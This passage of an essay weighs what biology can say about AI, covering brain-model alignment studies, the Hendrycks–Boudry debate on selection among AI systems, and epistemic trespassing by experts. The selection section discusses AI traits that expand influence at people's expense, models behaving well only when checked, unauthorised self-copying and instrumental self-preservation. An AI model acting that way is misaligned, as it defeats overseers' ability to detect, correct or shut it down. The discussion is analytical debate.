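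*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports the most negative result. To pass, a model had to beat strict controls, reproduce the pattern of similarities between brains, and pass two further tests. None of 146 comparisons passed. The test could detect known signals, but in one dataset even a comparison between different people's brains failed the pattern requirement. Some failures may therefore be due to limited data, and Jia doesn't present the result as a verdict on all language models.

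Changing a model and measuring the effect gives better evidence than a correlation. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that training models to match brain activity less closely also made them worse at language. This suggests that brains and models share something useful for language. But brain recordings of people reading contain information about the text, so this training could also remove information that any language system needs.

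The studies suggest that knowing what brains represent when they see or read is a modest guide to what a network will learn from similar material. But a match in representations doesn't show that a network has the brain's limits, efficiency or ability to reason.

### Selection among AI systems

Evolutionary theory may apply to AI more directly, because AI systems are subject to a kind of selection. Developers make different models, base new ones on old ones, and run more copies of those that customers prefer, which meets the three conditions for natural selection.

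In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argued that competition spreads the AI systems that are best at gaining influence, and that selection often favours selfish traits, meaning traits that expand AI's influence at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument. A system can be selfish in this sense without intending any harm. For example, a system that helps people build more capable but harder-to-understand successors is selfish because people lose some control.

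The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Nobody plans which animals will breed in the wild, whereas developers and customers choose AI systems with a purpose in mind. Boudry therefore says in *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* that domestication is a better comparison. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and could select AI systems for helpfulness in the same way, even in a highly competitive market.

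Both sides accept that selection can work on software. Boudry writes in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that it works "in silico just as well as in carbon". They disagree about which traits it will favour, which depends on how much a trait helps models spread and how often developers remove the models that have it. Suppose a selfish trait lets a model leave 10% more copies in each generation than its rivals. Starting from 1% of all copies, models with the trait would make up half after about 48 generations. If developers find and withdraw 20% of these models in each generation, their relative growth falls to 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, so the trait dies out. To stop it from spreading, developers have to withdraw more than one in eleven of these models in each generation.

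The comparison with domestication is weaker for traits that developers can't see. Breeders can usually tell when a dog bites, but a trait that makes models harder to understand would itself be harder to detect. Selection could then favour models that behave well whenever someone is checking. The comparison also assumes that people decide which systems get copied. If AI systems began to copy themselves without permission, their situation would be closer to that of wild animals.

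However, selection among AI models doesn't have to produce an animal's fear of death. An animal that dies young leaves no offspring, but switching off one copy of a model doesn't stop a company from making more. A model that always accepted being switched off could spread widely if customers preferred it. Animal instincts evolved under different conditions, so to apply evolutionary theory to AI, we have to ask what gets copied and who chooses it.

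A separate argument for expecting AI systems to protect themselves is that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to keep running. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch coffee if you're dead. Boudry finds this argument much weaker than the one from selection, but his reply to Hendrycks doesn't refute it.

### How much weight a biologist's opinion deserves

Like most people in this debate, Boudry is not an expert on everything he writes about, and he says in *The Selfish Machine*, a post about the paper, that he is "no AI expert". He has published on biological and cultural evolution, and he chose a co-author who has published on AI safety and is much more worried about AI than he is.

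In the philosophy paper *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) says that experts trespass when they pass judgement on questions in another field where they lack the necessary evidence or skills. For example, the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease, but medical researchers found that they didn't have the effects he described. Trespassing is hardest to avoid on what Ballantyne calls "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. Whether brains show the limits of AI is one of these questions. Biologists risk trespassing when they say what software can't do, as do forecasters when they estimate what a neuron does.

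Ballantyne considers three defences of trespassing on another field, one of which is that the field has nothing relevant to add. Jaeger comes close to this when he says that his case against machine judgement doesn't depend on experiments. This defence would work if his logical argument were sound, but he would have to know enough about computing to be sure that it is.

A trespasser might instead claim to have conclusive evidence. Ballantyne replies that anyone who thinks so should be able to explain why the debate continues. Roli and colleagues, who say that no algorithm can achieve AGI, need this defence, but the errors in their account of trained networks make the defence hard to accept.

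The third defence is that the trespasser's skills also work in the new field. Psychologists have found that skills transfer less often than people expect. In one study, Brazilian children who could calculate prices while selling food in the street failed at similar sums on paper. In another, boys practised shooting at an underwater target, and those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. They did better because both tasks depended on a principle they knew. A biologist's skills carry over to machines under much the same conditions. Experience in designing fair tests for pigeons is useful for testing language models, because both can pass a test by memorising the answers. Knowing how to record from neurons helps much less in predicting what a transformer will be able to do next year.

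Ballantyne recommends that people learn the other field, work with experts in it or answer a narrower question. A neuroscientist could estimate how much computing a machine would need if it had to perform as many operations as the brain has synaptic signals, and leave computer scientists to judge whether it would have to. Carlsmith consulted experts on the brain, though he suspected that they leaned towards low estimates. Ballantyne also points out that outsiders can't easily tell whether the experts they consult are typical.

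Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They think trespassing is justified more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided that the trespasser takes the relevant experts' opinions and the state of their debates very seriously.

It makes sense to trust neuroscientists over forecasters about how much energy the cortex uses or how often its neurons fire. Neuroscientists' views on what AI will never do deserve less weight, especially as several such predictions have already failed. Forecasters may be good at combining uncertain numbers, but a worm biologist is a better judge of how much computation a worm's brain does. There may be no experts to defer to on the date of AGI, since AI researchers have been wrong in both directions and the forecasts have often moved by decades.

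Published essays may also not represent what biologists as a group think, because people with strong opinions are more likely to write them and magazines look for striking quotations. Even the few researchers in one Quanta Magazine article disagreed. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, described AI as "discovering new routes to intelligence", while Srikanth Ramaswamy of Newcastle University said that artificial networks have "no way to reason" as a human brain does. Finding out which view is more common would require surveying a random sample of neuroscientists and evolutionary biologists, asking about particular tasks and dates, and recording how much each of them knows about current AI systems.
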